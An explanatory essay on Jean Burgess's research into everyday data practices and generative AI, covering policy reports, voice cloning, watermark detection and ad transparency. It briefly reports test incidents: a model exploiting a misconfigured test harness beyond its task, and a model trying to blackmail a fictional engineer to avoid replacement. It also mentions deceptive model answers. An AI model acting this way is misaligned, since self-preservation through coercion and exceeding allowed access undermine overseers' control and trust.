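# Jean Burgess on the Social Uptake of Generative AI in Everyday Life

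## Who is Jean Burgess, and what approach did Burgess bring to generative AI?

Jean Burgess is an Australian scholar of digital media at Queensland University of Technology (QUT) in Brisbane. Much of Burgess's work concerns what people do with large online platforms, where others publish, build or trade under the owner's rules. Burgess's earlier books include *YouTube: Online Video and Participatory Culture*, with Joshua Green, and *Twitter: A Biography* (2020), with Nancy Baym. According to the QUT staff profile *Distinguished Professor Jean Burgess*, Burgess was founding director of the university's Digital Media Research Centre from 2015 to 2020. In August 2020 Burgess became associate director of the Centre of Excellence for Automated Decision-Making and Society (ADM+S), which is funded by the Australian Research Council and has members from several universities. Since 2024 Burgess has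 also directed the QUT GenAI Lab, a research group on the social and cultural side of generative AI. The Australian Academy of the Humanities elected Burgess a fellow in 2021. It later elected Burgess to its council, according to the ADM+S Centre's report *ADM+S Researchers elected to Australian Academy of the Humanities* (2025). In October 2026 QUT announced that the academy had elected Burgess president (*Distinguished Professor Jean Burgess elected President of the Australian Academy of the Humanities*).

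Generative AI means AI systems that produce new text, images, sound, video or code in response to a request. Chatbots such as ChatGPT use large language models, which developers train on very large amounts of text to predict what comes next. Burgess had worked out an approach before turning to these systems. Its fullest statement is *Everyday Data Cultures*, by Burgess, Kath Albury, Anthony McCosker and Rowan Wilken, which Polity published in June 2022, about five months before ChatGPT appeared. The argument belongs to all four authors, and Albury and McCosker did part of the fieldwork behind it.

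### The case against Big Critique

The book is about datafication, the turning of ordinary activities into data that someone can collect, analyse and sell. Phones, apps and household sensors record a commute or an evening's viewing, and automated systems use these records to show the same people advertisements or recommendations. Burgess and colleagues object to one way of writing about datafication, which they call Big Critique, though they do not dispute that datafication happens or that it does harm. The term refers to urgent, polemical work, often on the scale of whole societies, that opposes the power of companies such as Google, Facebook and Amazon.

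Burgess and colleagues' main example is *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism* (2019), in which the Harvard business professor Shoshana Zuboff argues that companies collect the traces people leave online, turn them into predictions and use the predictions to manipulate behaviour. The Netflix film *The Social Dilemma* (2020) told a similar story, mostly through industry insiders. Burgess and colleagues object that the companies themselves want everyone to believe in this power. Platforms sell advertising by promising that they can influence people, and critics who warn that platforms can control people repeat the sales pitch but present it as a danger. Burgess and colleagues call this "criti-hype", a term they borrow from Lee Vinsel, a scholar of science and technology.

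They attribute both the hype and the alarm to the technological sublime, an older habit of viewing a technology with such awe or dread that it seems vast, unstoppable and beyond ordinary influence. David Nye used the term for an American attitude to technology, and Vincent Mosco applied it to the internet boom of the 1990s. In *Everyday Data Cultures* (2022), an ADM+S Centre podcast episode about the book, Burgess traced the idea from the grandeur of American mountains through railroads and bridges to Silicon Valley, and warned against believing in magical properties of technology, "whether they're good or evil".

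Burgess and her co-authors think alarmed criticism does real damage when it treats the machine as all-powerful, because this implies there is little to learn from the people who use it. They take a precedent from the media scholar Sonia Livingstone. In the United States after the Second World War, much research on mass communication served propaganda, while critics of the media concentrated on media power and neglected audiences. When researchers did study audiences, they found that people did not behave like the pliable mass that propagandists and critics had both imagined. Livingstone's *Audiences in an age of datafication* (2018) urges scholars to apply that lesson today and stop erasing audiences from theories of platform power.

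I would put more weight on this as an argument about rhetoric than as one about facts.

 

Critics and sellers of targeted advertising can both assume that it manipulates people and both be right, but whether it does must be settled by evidence. Burgess and colleagues raise the possibility, only as a "what if", that it does not work as its sellers promise. In that case, they note, following Tim Hwang, online advertising starts to look like a speculative bubble. Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist of technology, has made a related argument that criticism helps to make "AI" look like one definite thing when it never questions whether it is. *Computational Universalism, or, Attending to Relationalities at Scale* takes up her point, which could also apply to a framework centred on "data".

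The authors therefore conclude that research should start from what people do with these systems. They make the guarded claim that users are active agents "in certain ways, at certain times and within certain constraints". They draw on their own fieldwork, close readings of online culture and a good deal of other people's research. The book opens with short scenes from around the world, which they say mix fact with fiction, so the scenes help explain what the authors mean but are not evidence for it.

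### Intimacies, literacies, publics

The book sorts everyday practice into three arenas. One of these, intimacies, covers the ways people come to know themselves and one another through data. Albury and McCosker worked on a study of safety and wellbeing on dating apps, and on the ADM+S Centre's podcast Albury described an interviewee who was a bisexual trans man in a regional town. The apps sorted people into binary categories that did not suit him, so he logged in as a man looking for men, logged out, and set up another profile as a woman looking for women. This let him meet the people he wanted to meet and, for his safety, stay out of sight of those who might out him.

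Data literacy usually means the ability to read, analyse and argue with data. The authors add a vernacular kind, which people pick up informally and mostly from each other. McCosker's example was Uber drivers, some of whom can explain in detail how they weigh the reward of a ride against the time and labour it will take. Drivers in the same place build up this knowledge together as they find out how the app responds.

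Albury illustrated publics, the arena in which people act on data collectively, with a campaign called Everybody Visible. Doulas, breastfeeding advocates, pole dancers and sex workers on Instagram had little in common except posting pictures of unclothed bodies, and they had noticed their posts getting less engagement. Instagram denied "shadowbanning", or hiding posts without telling the people who made them. The users posted different kinds of content and checked whether other people could see it, a home-made version of the A/B tests that technology companies run. Then, on an agreed day, they shared hashtags and flooded company executives' tagged pages with naked images. Albury said the campaign won an admission from staff at Meta, which owns Instagram, that there had been some suppression of such images.

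Users can still do harm. Albury also talked about smart home devices as tools of control in abusive households. Burgess mocked the picture of Big Tech as Mordor and everyone else as living in Hobbiton, where nothing bad could happen behind the door, and thought it was wrong, disempowering and "actually quite dangerous".

### From data to generative AI

Burgess restated the case as sole author in *Everyday data cultures: beyond Big Critique and the technological sublime* (2022), a two-page piece for the Curmudgeon Corner of the journal *AI & Society*. It went into print in 2023 but was online by 23 June 2022, so it too predates ChatGPT. Burgess writes about AI and automation in city life, and looks to the practical solutions of communities and individuals for "resources of hope" about where AI might go.

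Much of the approach carries over to generative AI with little change. Talk about chatbots swings between rapture and doom, as talk about data did, and people again find uses that no designer planned and teach them to each other. One of the book's opening scenes seems to foreshadow these uses. Soya, a fifty-year-old Japanese man, used AI face-editing apps to present himself as a young woman with a motorcycle, and his social media account became successful. He began for fun and continued because of the "likes". His case raises the question of authenticity, which Burgess and colleagues later studied in a separate project.

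Other parts need extending to cover generative AI, which Burgess addressed directly in a 2023 report to government and a 2024 lecture. The systems in the book mostly sort, rank and track what people have already done, whereas a generative model makes something new from patterns in material that other people produced. In *(Un)stable diffusions*, McKelvey, Redden and colleagues (2024) stress that nobody could have trained the large models without public data and public participation, and that the big firms probably could not have afforded the computing without the hype. People who have never opened a chatbot are therefore involved in generative AI, and a framework built around use has to include them. Shared learning may also be harder. Instagram's users could check whether a post appeared on someone else's page, but a chatbot answers in private and differently each time, so a group has less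 to compare.

Part of the 2022 argument has also weakened. Burgess and colleagues wrote that even the smartest technologies never work as seamlessly as the marketing or the panic suggests. That was a fair description of smart speakers and recommendation feeds, but generative models have since become far more capable than anything in the book. The case for studying users doesn't need to depend on technology working badly, however, because the Uber drivers' calculations would be just as interesting if the app worked perfectly.

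### How well the argument holds up

Bogdanova (2024), who reviewed the book for the *International Journal of Communication*, welcomed its change of perspective but found its concepts "rather intuitive and fuzzy". It is hard to tell what counts as everyday, and the people in the examples include the pop star Lil Nas X, professional data journalists, activists and sex workers. This vagueness matters because people whose income or cause depends on visibility have unusually strong reasons to learn how a platform works, so relying on them as examples will tend to overstate what everyone else can do.

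The objection doesn't apply to at least one case. Every year Spotify gives its listeners a summary of their listening and a hashtag for sharing it, and Burgess described how users mock the results. Their examples are very ordinary, such as a favourite song of the year that turns out to be white noise for sleeping, or the one nursery rhyme that stops a child crying in the car. Yet these users are still posting under Spotify's hashtag, and their jokes seem to have done Spotify no harm, whereas the campaigners who got an admission out of Instagram were organised and had a lot at stake.

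The defence of large-scale criticism starts from that gap between practice and effect. Couldry's *Recovering critique in an age of datafication* (2020) predates the book and argues against a different target, actor-network theory. This approach, associated with Bruno Latour, traces in detail how people and things become connected and distrusts explanations from larger forces such as "society". Couldry also has a stake in the debate about the book, which discusses *The Costs of Connection*, written by Couldry and Ulises Mejias, as Big Critique. Couldry grants that detailed description is valuable, but worries that ever finer description never reaches the question of why this social order is emerging and whose interests it serves. Couldry thinks answering that question requires a theory of capitalism and of the power institutions have to define what counts as real.

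Credit is one of Couldry's examples, taken from the sociologists Marion Fourcade and Kieran Healy. In the United States, the idea that poor people should get better terms because they are poor has largely given way to the idea that terms should depend only on a person's past credit behaviour. A researcher could interview borrowers about their workarounds for years and miss that poverty no longer counted as a reason for better terms. However, not all of Couldry's argument counts against Burgess. Couldry also faults actor-network theory for putting people and things on the same level and losing sight of human intention, and Burgess agrees with Couldry on this point.

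Yu (2025) examines users in *A New Source of the Self?*, which reanalyses 46 interviews and think-aloud sessions from nine English towns and cities. They took place from 2016 to 2019, before generative AI was in wide use. Yu draws on domestication theory, which Roger Silverstone and colleagues developed to explain how a technology such as television becomes part of household routine. Yu argues that the market does more of the domesticating with data, because companies monitor what people do and adjust what they show them, often before any friction arises. The interviewees were active users, and one refreshed an Instagram feed to "trick the system", but even sceptical interviewees tended to treat data as a reflection of reality. A manager on a computer science project said of a dull social media feed, "if it's boring, then that's what I am now", and a paralegal who got poor recommendations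 from LinkedIn responded by giving it more data.

The paralegal is an awkward case for Burgess and colleagues. The paralegal acts deliberately on a data system, much as they would predict, but the action feeds the system. Yu's point about market power has less support. Yu backs it by citing Zuboff, so it is a premise brought to the interviews rather than a result of them. Yu uses the interviews to illustrate a theory and doesn't try to establish what causes people to respond as they do.

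To the charge that they let companies off, the authors have a reasonable answer. They offer the framework as a way of paying attention, a "mode of attention" in Bogdanova's summary, and nothing in it requires them to deny corporate power. They write of Big Tech's exploitation of data, credit Zuboff with drawing notice to urgent problems, and point out that people with little access to digital technology can still be subject to these systems. Burgess has studied corporate power directly too. The publications that QUT lists include a 2024 article on how Meta explains its advertising to users, and one of its co-authors is Mark Andrejevic, whose *Automated Media* also appears in the book as an example of Big Critique. (Andrejevic hosted the podcast as well, so the dispute is evidently a friendly one.)

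As a way of paying attention, the framework holds up fairly well against Couldry and Yu's criticism, since a researcher can watch users closely and still ask who profits. But in places it includes a stronger claim, that everyday practices shape the companies' systems and add "friction and noise" to their business models. This is a claim about cause and effect, and a collection of telling cases cannot show how large the effect is. Friction also doesn't always help the people who cause it. Ad blocking could end up disabling the open web and leaving the biggest platforms stronger, according to an argument the framework takes from Julian Thomas.

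## What does Burgess say generative AI is changing, and which risks matter?

On 29 November 2022, the day before OpenAI released ChatGPT, Burgess and a QUT colleague, Aaron Snoswell, published *The Galactica AI model was trained on scientific knowledge* (Snoswell and Burgess, 2022). Meta had trained Galactica, a large language model, partly on scientific papers and promised that it could "store, combine and reason about scientific knowledge". The model had already flopped by the time the article appeared, after a public demonstration that lasted three days. When Snoswell and Burgess asked it to explain technical concepts from their own fields, it used the right buzzwords but got the details wrong, for example by mixing up related algorithms.

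On the news site The Conversation, they argued that if only an expert can check Galactica's explanations, they are no use to anyone who needs something explained. At best, they said, the model is a fancy autocomplete for people who already know the subject. They also expected it to make fake papers easier to produce when peer reviewers were already overworked. They attributed some of the model's overconfidence to its training material, because published science leans towards certainty and positive results. They also blamed Meta, which had dissolved its Responsible Innovation team earlier that year.

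Snoswell and Burgess gave no error rate, and asking one model a few questions can't establish one. Their point about checking doesn't depend on the rate, because it applies to any system whose mistakes look just like its correct answers. Checking may matter more as mistakes get rarer, because people stop looking for them.

### A report for government

In February 2023 Ed Husic, then Australia's minister for industry and science, asked for advice on the new generative AI models. The National Science and Technology Council commissioned a report through the country's learned academies, and Bell, Burgess and colleagues (2023) delivered the *Generative AI Rapid Research Information Report* on 24 March. They were asked what opportunities and risks the technology would bring over the next two, five and ten years, and what other advanced economies had done about AI since ChatGPT's launch. Burgess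 was one of four lead authors, with Genevieve Bell, Julian Thomas and Shazia Sadiq. They gathered evidence and made no policy recommendations, so readers can infer little from the report about which policies Burgess herself would support.

The authors point out that most people never use a model directly. They use a service that a company has built on one, such as ChatGPT, which processes both the request on its way to the model and the answer on its way back. The company typically adds its own instructions and the earlier part of the conversation to what the user typed, and it may screen the request for forbidden subjects. The model then predicts a reply piece by piece, and the company can screen that too before the user sees it.

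Anyone who wants to study or regulate generative AI has to distinguish the model from the product built on it, because the same model can behave differently in two products. A refusal or a chummy tone may result from a product decision more than from the training data. Burgess was already familiar with this kind of issue from years of studying platforms.

Bell and colleagues sort the risks into three classes: technical, contextual and social, and systemic. Galactica's confident errors would be a technical risk, since they came from the model and its training data. Contextual and social risks depend on where people use a system. A wrong answer about a chemical reaction is harmless in a pub quiz but may be serious in a laboratory. A systemic risk affects a whole economy or society, as when a few companies control the most advanced technology. The classes are useful mainly because fixing one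 kind of risk can leave the others unchanged. A more accurate model makes fewer errors but doesn't reduce the concentration of power, and could increase it if everyone comes to depend on the company that owns the model.

The authors also warned that heightened fears about AI, including existential ones, could polarise debate. This resembles Burgess's complaint about Big Critique, that alarm leaves ordinary people with nothing to do except be afraid. But the warning leaves open whether the fears are justified, since a problem can be both divisive and real, as climate change has been.

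### What ADM+S asked of the Senate

A year later, ADM+S researchers did make recommendations, in the *ADM+S Submission to the Senate Select Committee on Adopting Artificial Intelligence* (Weatherall, Angus and colleagues, 2024). The legal scholar Kimberlee Weatherall led the submission, and Burgess was one of fifteen contributors. They tell readers not to assume that every contributor agrees with every point, so the submission shows what Burgess was willing to sign, which may differ from what Burgess would have written alone.

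Weatherall and colleagues begin with that month's product launches. OpenAI had just demonstrated GPT-4o, which takes in text, sound, images and video and replies in a lifelike voice, with sighs and laughter. Meta was putting a single assistant into WhatsApp, Facebook and Instagram, and Microsoft was adding AI to products people already used. Weatherall and colleagues concluded that AI was turning from a research field into a consumer product, and that Australians would end up using it whether or not they chose to. OpenAI's polished web page made the GPT-4o launch easier to follow, but the lack of a formal research paper made it harder to examine.

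Some of the risks they list, such as biased training data, cheap scams and misinformation, are well known but, they insist, still unsolved. They think other risks deserve more study. People may trust a human-sounding system more readily and tell it more, which makes them easier to manipulate and puts their privacy at risk. "Agentic" systems carry out chains of tasks with less supervision, and someone has to work out how to control them or align them with legitimate human goals. The largest models' abilities had surprised even experts, and in some cases the models had given users deceptive answers. The risk of releasing a model is hard to judge if nobody can foresee its abilities.

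Weatherall and colleagues draw their main argument about regulation from aviation. Safety engineers there know that a system without errors can still be unsafe, because accidents also arise from how organisations work and how people communicate. Weatherall and colleagues want the same sociotechnical approach to AI, which treats a technology and the people and institutions around it as one thing. They cite Google's embarrassment over its Gemini image generator as a sign that controlling bias only in the output doesn't work. They argue that regulators should also look at how an organisation decides where to use AI, what internal checks it has, and how well people understand the system's limits.

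They also want the law to act earlier. Courts mostly deal with harm after someone has sued, but AI can harm more people, and faster, than that process was built to handle. So developers and the organisations that deploy their systems should have to assess and reduce risks during design, and keep monitoring afterwards. When a system does a little harm to many people, none of them has much reason to sue alone, so the group suggests class actions or giving representative bodies a right to bring claims. They also noticed that, because a service is different from a model, Australia's consumer guarantees seem likely to cover the company that provides an app but not the company that built the model underneath it.

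The group compared two foreign systems. Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making sets out steps that government bodies must follow when they automate decisions, whatever technology they use. The group found it simple enough to be an appealing first step for Australia, though it has few ways to forbid a harmful use outright. The European Union's AI Act forbids some uses, including overbroad social scoring, and requires operators to reduce the risks of high-risk systems to "acceptable" levels. The group thought its very complex drafting was a weakness. They also doubted that the technical standards bodies Europe relies on have the legitimacy or expertise to decide what level of risk is acceptable in areas such as policing.

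Regulation is only part of what they ask for. They want Australia to pay for more research on AI safety, including social research, and to join British and American work on testing advanced models. They want better public education, less digital exclusion and firmer rules for government's own use of AI. They would also count environmental damage as a safety matter, and cite an estimate that every 26 queries to GPT-3 in Australia would evaporate about half a litre of water. (GPT-3 was four years old by then, so the figure is of little help with newer systems.)

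The government instead backed away from its planned mandatory guardrails for AI in favour of existing laws, according to Michael West Media's *Fears rogue AI could lead to ultimate demise of humans*. Andrew Leigh was one of the senior Labor figures who favoured light regulation, although he also counted AI among the major risks to the human race. The Productivity Commission, which advises the government on economic policy, has argued that AI-specific regulation should be a "last resort", because badly designed rules could slow innovation.

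That is a fair concern, but the submission contains a good reply to it. Regulators overseas have often dealt with AI by using consumer and privacy rights that Australian law lacked in 2024, and reform had been extremely slow, so the advice to use existing law offered Australians less than it would have offered Europeans. The public seems to favour stricter rules. The University of Queensland (2026) reported that 94 per cent of 933 Australians surveyed expected AI systems to be at least as safe as commercial aviation. I'd be careful with that number, since it is easy to want very high safety standards when nobody has mentioned the trade-offs.

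### The Steve Jones lecture

In June 2024, about five weeks after the submission, Burgess gave the annual Steve Jones lecture at the International Communication Association conference. *The Critical Role of Communication and Media Research* (Bruns, 2024) contains her colleague Axel Bruns's notes on the lecture, not a transcript, so some of the wording and emphasis may be his.

Burgess's main claim was that AI had taken on new roles in the media. Older systems on digital platforms analysed things and made decisions, such as which post to show first or which to take down. Newer systems still do this, but they are also expressive, communicative and "agentive", meaning they make things, talk to people and act for them. This changes what communication scholars have to study. A chatbot that summarises the news is a media system because people read what it produces, and it also becomes a platform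 once other companies build products on it.

Burgess also asked who would pay for generative AI. It needs enormous amounts of computing power and energy, and Google had signalled that it might charge for AI-powered search, which would be a big change for a service that advertising had always funded. Weatherall and colleagues had made the related point in May that a paid tier would put important web services out of some people's reach. The QUT GenAI Lab later listed an article by its researcher Kevin Witzenberger and Michael Richardson of UNSW, who described Microsoft trying to recover its AI costs by raising prices and adding advertisements, so users may face both.

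Burgess compared generative AI to the iPhone, which Apple launched without an App Store and which some critics dismissed as a comparatively dumb device. The store then let outside developers add to the phone, and made Apple a platform company. She argued that generative AI was still unsettled, so scholars should expect surprises, and their research could help shape what it became. Her claim about surprises is easier to accept than her claim about the influence of research, because she also said that researchers' access to data was severely limited and perhaps getting worse. People who can't see how a system works will find it hard to change, unless they can persuade a regulator or the public to act.

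Burgess said that some of the excitement about generative AI was hype and some of the reaction to it was criti-hype, but that there was "much more going on" than either. The introduction to Bruns's notes also includes a dig at artificial general intelligence, the idea of AI that could match people at almost any intellectual task, as something that always seems to be just around the corner. There is no good reason to attribute that remark to Burgess.

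### Extinction and alignment

Burgess has no known public position on whether AI could wipe out humanity, and has made no known statement alone on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals that people intend. The closest is the question about controlling agents that the group raised in its 2024 submission. That submission is also the only one on AI regulation among the policy papers listed under Burgess's name by APO, an online collection of policy research. Thomson, Doyuran and Burgess (2025) wrote about a much narrower risk in *Google's SynthID is the latest tool for catching AI-made content*, explaining that the detector worked mainly on material from Google's own AI services and that only early testers could use it.

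The lab's news page carries an article on existential risk that could easily mislead someone looking for Burgess's opinion, because Burgess didn't write it. In *Does AI pose an existential risk?* (Snoswell, Shafiabady and colleagues, 2025), five researchers answer the question separately. Three say no and two say yes, and only Snoswell is from Burgess's lab.

Snoswell and Niusha Shafiabady of the Australian Catholic University disagreed about where the technology was going. Snoswell described current systems as "stochastic parrots", which predict likely words without understanding them, and thought their progress was incremental, unsustainable and inherently limited. Shafiabady thought the leading models were rapidly gaining general abilities, which made large-scale misuse more likely and could erode human control. She wanted enforceable limits and rigorous testing before release.

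Snoswell also argued that every risk from AI comes from human choices, so people should work on oversight and institutions instead of speculating about superintelligence. This is probably closer to Burgess's way of thinking, but it doesn't support Snoswell's answer of no, because tracing a danger to human decisions doesn't make it smaller. Seyedali Mirjalili of Torrens University was also more worried about people than about machines, but answered yes because people could use AI in weapons and surveillance to destroy civilisation.

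### What has dated

Bell and colleagues wrote in 2023 that the models "are not intelligent". If they meant that the models don't think as people do, the claim is still open to philosophical debate. But many readers must have taken it as a claim about what the models could do, and that claim is now badly out of date. In July 2025, models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians, and AI has since solved open research problems too. Snoswell had less excuse for making his judgment, since he made it more than two months after the Olympiad.

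The 2023 report also says how many parameters (the values a model learns in training) GPT-4 has, but contradicts the figure in a footnote. OpenAI had released GPT-4 ten days earlier and kept its size secret. The report's argument doesn't depend on the figure, but the inconsistency shows how little a government's own advisers could find out about a product that anyone could pay to use.

The authors' caution about forecasting has held up better. The council had asked them to look ten years ahead, and a confident forecast from March 2023 would most likely look far too modest less than four years later. But the phrase "are not intelligent" was also a sort of forecast, since it encouraged readers to disregard certain possibilities. The authors would have done well to be as cautious there.

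Burgess's 2024 remarks have held up well by comparison. When Burgess spoke of agentive systems, most people had seen them only in demonstrations. Agents now often finish software work that would take a skilled person a day or more. The iPhone comparison partly explains this change. Outside developers built a great deal on top of the models, as they had on the phone, but the models also became much more capable, which a scholar looking only for new uses would have missed.

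Weatherall and colleagues' question about how to control agents has become urgent. OpenAI's *o1 System Card* (2024), a safety report on a new model, describes a hacking exercise in which the target server failed to start. The model found a misconfigured part of the test system, used it to start the target and made the target print the answer. In tests described in Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4 (2025), the model often tried to blackmail a fictional engineer to avoid being replaced. Both models were still in testing, which is a problem for the view that AI should be regulated only where customers use it. The aviation argument fits these incidents much better, because a company's arrangements for testing its own models are the kind of internal control that the group wanted regulators to examine.

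## How do Burgess and colleagues study generative AI in use?

Burgess's 2025 and 2026 publications on generative AI are mostly about authenticity, meaning whether something is what it appears to be, including who or what made it. The latest is a pilot survey on synthetic voices in the media, led by Phoebe Matich of QUT. QUT's information sheet for participants, *Understanding Voice AI and Authenticity Issues in Media Contexts* (2026), lists Burgess and Michael Richardson as associate researchers. Sixty-one people took part, and Matich said they did not represent the Australian population.

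Participants' attitudes to voice AI were largely negative, according to ADM+S's *New research reveals Australians’ concerns about authenticity and trust in Voice AI* (2026). Many felt "disappointed and cheated" when they realised a voice they had been listening to was synthetic. They minded this less in fiction and lifestyle programmes than in factual ones. One participant thought a human should express anything worth expressing, except where a synthetic voice served as "a prosthetic for someone who can't speak".

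A survey of 61 people can help identify the kinds of objections that exist, but it can't show how common they are. It also depends on people having noticed the voices, since someone who never realised that a presenter was synthetic would have no disappointment to report.

### The Generative Authenticity project

The survey belongs to a larger ADM+S project, which Burgess leads with Richardson, Christopher Leckie and Anthony McCosker. ADM+S's *Generative Authenticity* examines what generative AI does to authenticity, and what happens to people when institutions adopt technical systems for checking it, which the team calls "authenticity infrastructure". Some of these systems may greatly affect people who had no say in adopting them.

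One aim is to map "Authenticity-as-a-Service", which seems to mean the business of selling checks on whether content or people are genuine. The name follows "software as a service", in which customers rent software instead of owning it. A bank, for example, can pay a specialist company to check whether a caller is really its customer. The team wants to know how such companies work and make money. This matters because a check that often fails for one group of people could do much more harm if every bank bought it than if a single newsroom used it.

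The team also plans to simulate realistic situations in what it calls a Generative AI Test Range, and to compare how well competing automated techniques work in them. Realism matters because a detector that does well on clean studio recordings may fail on a bad phone line. The team then wants to study what happens after a technique produces a result, including how to explain that result to the person it concerns. These are all still aims, and the project's main publications so far are about voice.

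### What the voice paper found

*Voice AI and authenticity* (Burgess, Carlon and colleagues, 2025) is a working paper that reviews the history of synthetic voices, recent controversies, technical research and the law. It has twenty authors and contains no new experiment. Burgess and her colleagues disclosed that they used Claude, ChatGPT and Microsoft Copilot to organise notes and help with a table, then rewrote and checked the results.

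They begin in the late 1700s with Wolfgang von Kempelen's speaking machine, which had bellows for lungs, a reed for the glottis and a leather chamber that the operator shaped by hand. In the 1800s Londoners heard the Euphonia, a talking automaton with a keyboard, and thought its voice sounded as if it came from a crypt. At the 1939 New York World's Fair, operators used keys and pedals to make Bell Labs' VODER talk, sing and laugh. Engineers later joined snippets of recorded speech, which left audible glitches. From 2016, Google DeepMind's WaveNet used neural networks to produce more natural voices.

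The history also shows that people don't always want a synthetic voice to sound human. Antares introduced Auto-Tune in 1997 to correct a singer's pitch without anyone noticing. A year later Cher's "Believe" made the effect obvious, and musicians began using it as an instrument. Fans of Vocaloid, a Japanese singing synthesiser, built a culture around its character Hatsune Miku. A community can therefore find a voice authentic while knowing it is artificial, which is much the kind of response that Burgess's earlier work on everyday data cultures would lead one to look for.

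Burgess and colleagues think generative AI changes synthetic voices in four ways. The voices sound more realistic, reply without a telltale delay, can copy a particular person without that person's involvement, and come built into models that also write the words. They explain the copying through Tortoise, a voice-cloning system from 2023. Tortoise turns clips of someone speaking into embeddings, sets of numbers that capture something of how the person sounds. It uses these numbers to turn a new sentence into a sequence of sound units, then a spectrogram (a picture of the sound's frequencies over time), and finally audio. Another model ranks several attempts so the system can keep the best.

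The numbers in an embedding are hard to interpret, but the way a system represents a voice limits what it can copy. It may reproduce the texture of a voice but lose the rhythm of a long sentence. Burgess and colleagues add that commercial systems were not designed to capture how a North Queenslander talks, for example. This may make some fakes easier to detect for now, but it also means the technology serves some speakers worse than others.

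Much of the paper is about things that have already gone wrong. The Sydney radio station CADA used a synthetic host called Thy for six months without telling listeners, and the media regulator said the station had no obligation to tell them. Guardian reporters showed that cloned voices could get past the voice check at Centrelink, Australia's welfare agency. The engineering firm Arup lost $25 million after a finance worker in Hong Kong believed a fake call from its chief financial officer.

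Cloning also makes it easier to deny a real recording. In the Indian state of Tamil Nadu, the politician Palanivel Thiagarajan said that two damaging audio clips were fakes. Forensic analysts found one too poor to assess and judged the other 87 per cent likely to be real. Burgess and colleagues take this to show that people can now cast doubt on genuine recordings. Their conclusion goes a little further than their evidence, since they also call the forensic analysis inconclusive. Still, anyone can now claim that a damaging recording of them was made with AI, and some of those claims will be true.

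A collection of news stories can't show how common any of this is. Burgess and colleagues acknowledge this and cite the International AI Safety Report of January 2025 on how little systematic evidence there was about malicious voice cloning. They also note that most scams are more mundane.

### Can anyone detect or prevent a cloned voice?

The most effective detectors they describe start with a model trained on large amounts of genuine speech, which developers then train further on a smaller set of real and fake samples. Meta's Wav2Vec, a popular starting point, was trained mainly on European and American speakers, so it may do worse on Australians. Few public recordings of Australian voices exist to correct this, and training the base model from scratch originally took a week on 128 graphics processors.

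Burgess and colleagues suggest that longer conversations will reveal that a voice is synthetic, because even its imitations of human mistakes will be too consistent. They don't test this, and it is one of the paper's weaker arguments, since a developer who knows that detectors look for consistency can train a model to vary its mistakes.

Companies have tried to prevent misuse with rules about consent, but the rules are often easy to get round. Consumer Reports tested six voice-cloning products between September 2024 and January 2025, and four let the testers easily clone a voice from publicly available audio. Australian copyright law offers little help, because it protects a recording of a voice but not the voice itself. Denmark's government proposed requiring consent for realistic imitations of a person's voice or appearance. Burgess and colleagues see a drawback in this proposal too, because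 giving people something like a property right in their voices helps create a market for voices.

They are also suspicious of the market for detection, because several companies that sell it also sell voice generation and so can profit from both the problem and the remedy. Their own practical contribution is a set of posters, activities and online guides that ADM+S developed with Tactical Tech, a non-profit. Libraries and community groups can use these to teach people about cloned voices and scams. The paper doesn't include a trial to test whether the posters help people hang up on a convincing imitation of a relative.

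### Following one image through SynthID

Thomson and colleagues wrote about Google's SynthID watermark in June 2025. Google DeepMind uses deep learning models to add these watermarks and to look for them. If someone asks a Google image generator for a picture of a flooded street, SynthID adds a pattern that people can't see but other software can read. When the picture spreads online, a journalist can upload it to SynthID Detector, which finds the pattern and shows that Google's AI made at least part of the picture.

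Thomson, Elif Buse Doyuran and Burgess explain that the detector detects a watermark and can't identify AI-generated content without one. At that time, only Google's products and a couple of others added the watermark, so the detector would have found nothing if the picture had come from ChatGPT. A journalist who took the missing watermark as proof of a real photograph would be making a serious mistake.

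Even a detector that recognised every company's watermark wouldn't settle whether the picture was authentic. It could help establish which software made the picture, but the journalist wants to know whether the street flooded. A real photograph of a flood ten years ago becomes misleading when someone posts it as yesterday's news, and it has no AI watermark to find. A newspaper might also use an AI-generated picture of a flood as an illustration and label it honestly.

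Other methods also have weaknesses. Content Credentials, a scheme for attaching a file's edit history to it, depends on metadata, which often disappears when someone uploads the file to social media or converts it to another format. People can look for visual mistakes such as extra fingers, but better models make fewer. Automated detectors are less reliable when someone has used AI to edit human work, and those that universities use to catch plagiarism are known to be biased against non-native English speakers.

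Thomson and colleagues therefore recommend combining several tools with other information and knowledge of the context. According to the voice paper, professional fact-checkers already do something similar, and tend to rely more on traditional journalistic methods and expert advice than on AI detectors. A partial tool can still be quite useful. A watermark is good evidence of where a picture came from, and a missing one would be more informative if more companies used the same system. But some open-source developers and smaller companies don't add watermarks, and someone who wants to deceive people can use those models.

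Thomson and colleagues also doubt that watermarks are enough when people have to decide in real time. An emergency operator, for example, needs to know during the call whether the caller is human.

### Donated advertisements

Facebook advertising is hard to study from outside because each user sees different advertisements, which soon disappear. The Australian Ad Observatory, an ADM+S project, collects them from volunteers, who install a browser plugin that records the personalised advertisements in their Facebook feeds, along with the targeting information that Meta attaches. Volunteers can also give details such as their age, gender, income and political preference, so that researchers can compare what different groups see.

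By February 2023, the project's 1,817 volunteers had donated 789,557 observations of 336,568 different advertisements. The volunteers were older and more often male than Australian Facebook users in general. The plugin also missed advertisements in Facebook's phone app, where many people see most of theirs.

Burgess, Carah and colleagues (2024), in *Why Am I Seeing This Ad?*, used these data to examine the feature of that name, which Meta offers as an explanation of its targeting. First, in January 2023, Burgess and Nicholas Carah spent three days collecting 180 advertisements from their own Facebook and Instagram feeds, with screenshots of the explanations. The team then looked for the same patterns in the Observatory's much larger collection.

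In their own sample, 74 per cent of the advertisements had only a "core" explanation, which gave basic facts such as age and location and sometimes an interest. Another 19 per cent also had a "custom" explanation, for example that the advertiser had uploaded a list that included the user's details. One per cent had a "lookalike" explanation, that the user resembled the advertiser's customers. The Observatory data were similar. Forty per cent of observations gave only age, gender and location, and a further 27 per cent added interests.

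Burgess and Carah found some of these explanations hard to believe. Meta said in one that the Queensland Performing Arts Centre wanted to reach adults in Australia, but a Brisbane venue is unlikely to want its advertisement shown indiscriminately across the country. They suggested that the centre might have chosen a narrower audience that Meta didn't mention, or might have started with a broad one and let Meta's machine learning find the people most likely to respond. In the second case, Meta's explanation would be true but would leave out most of what had happened.

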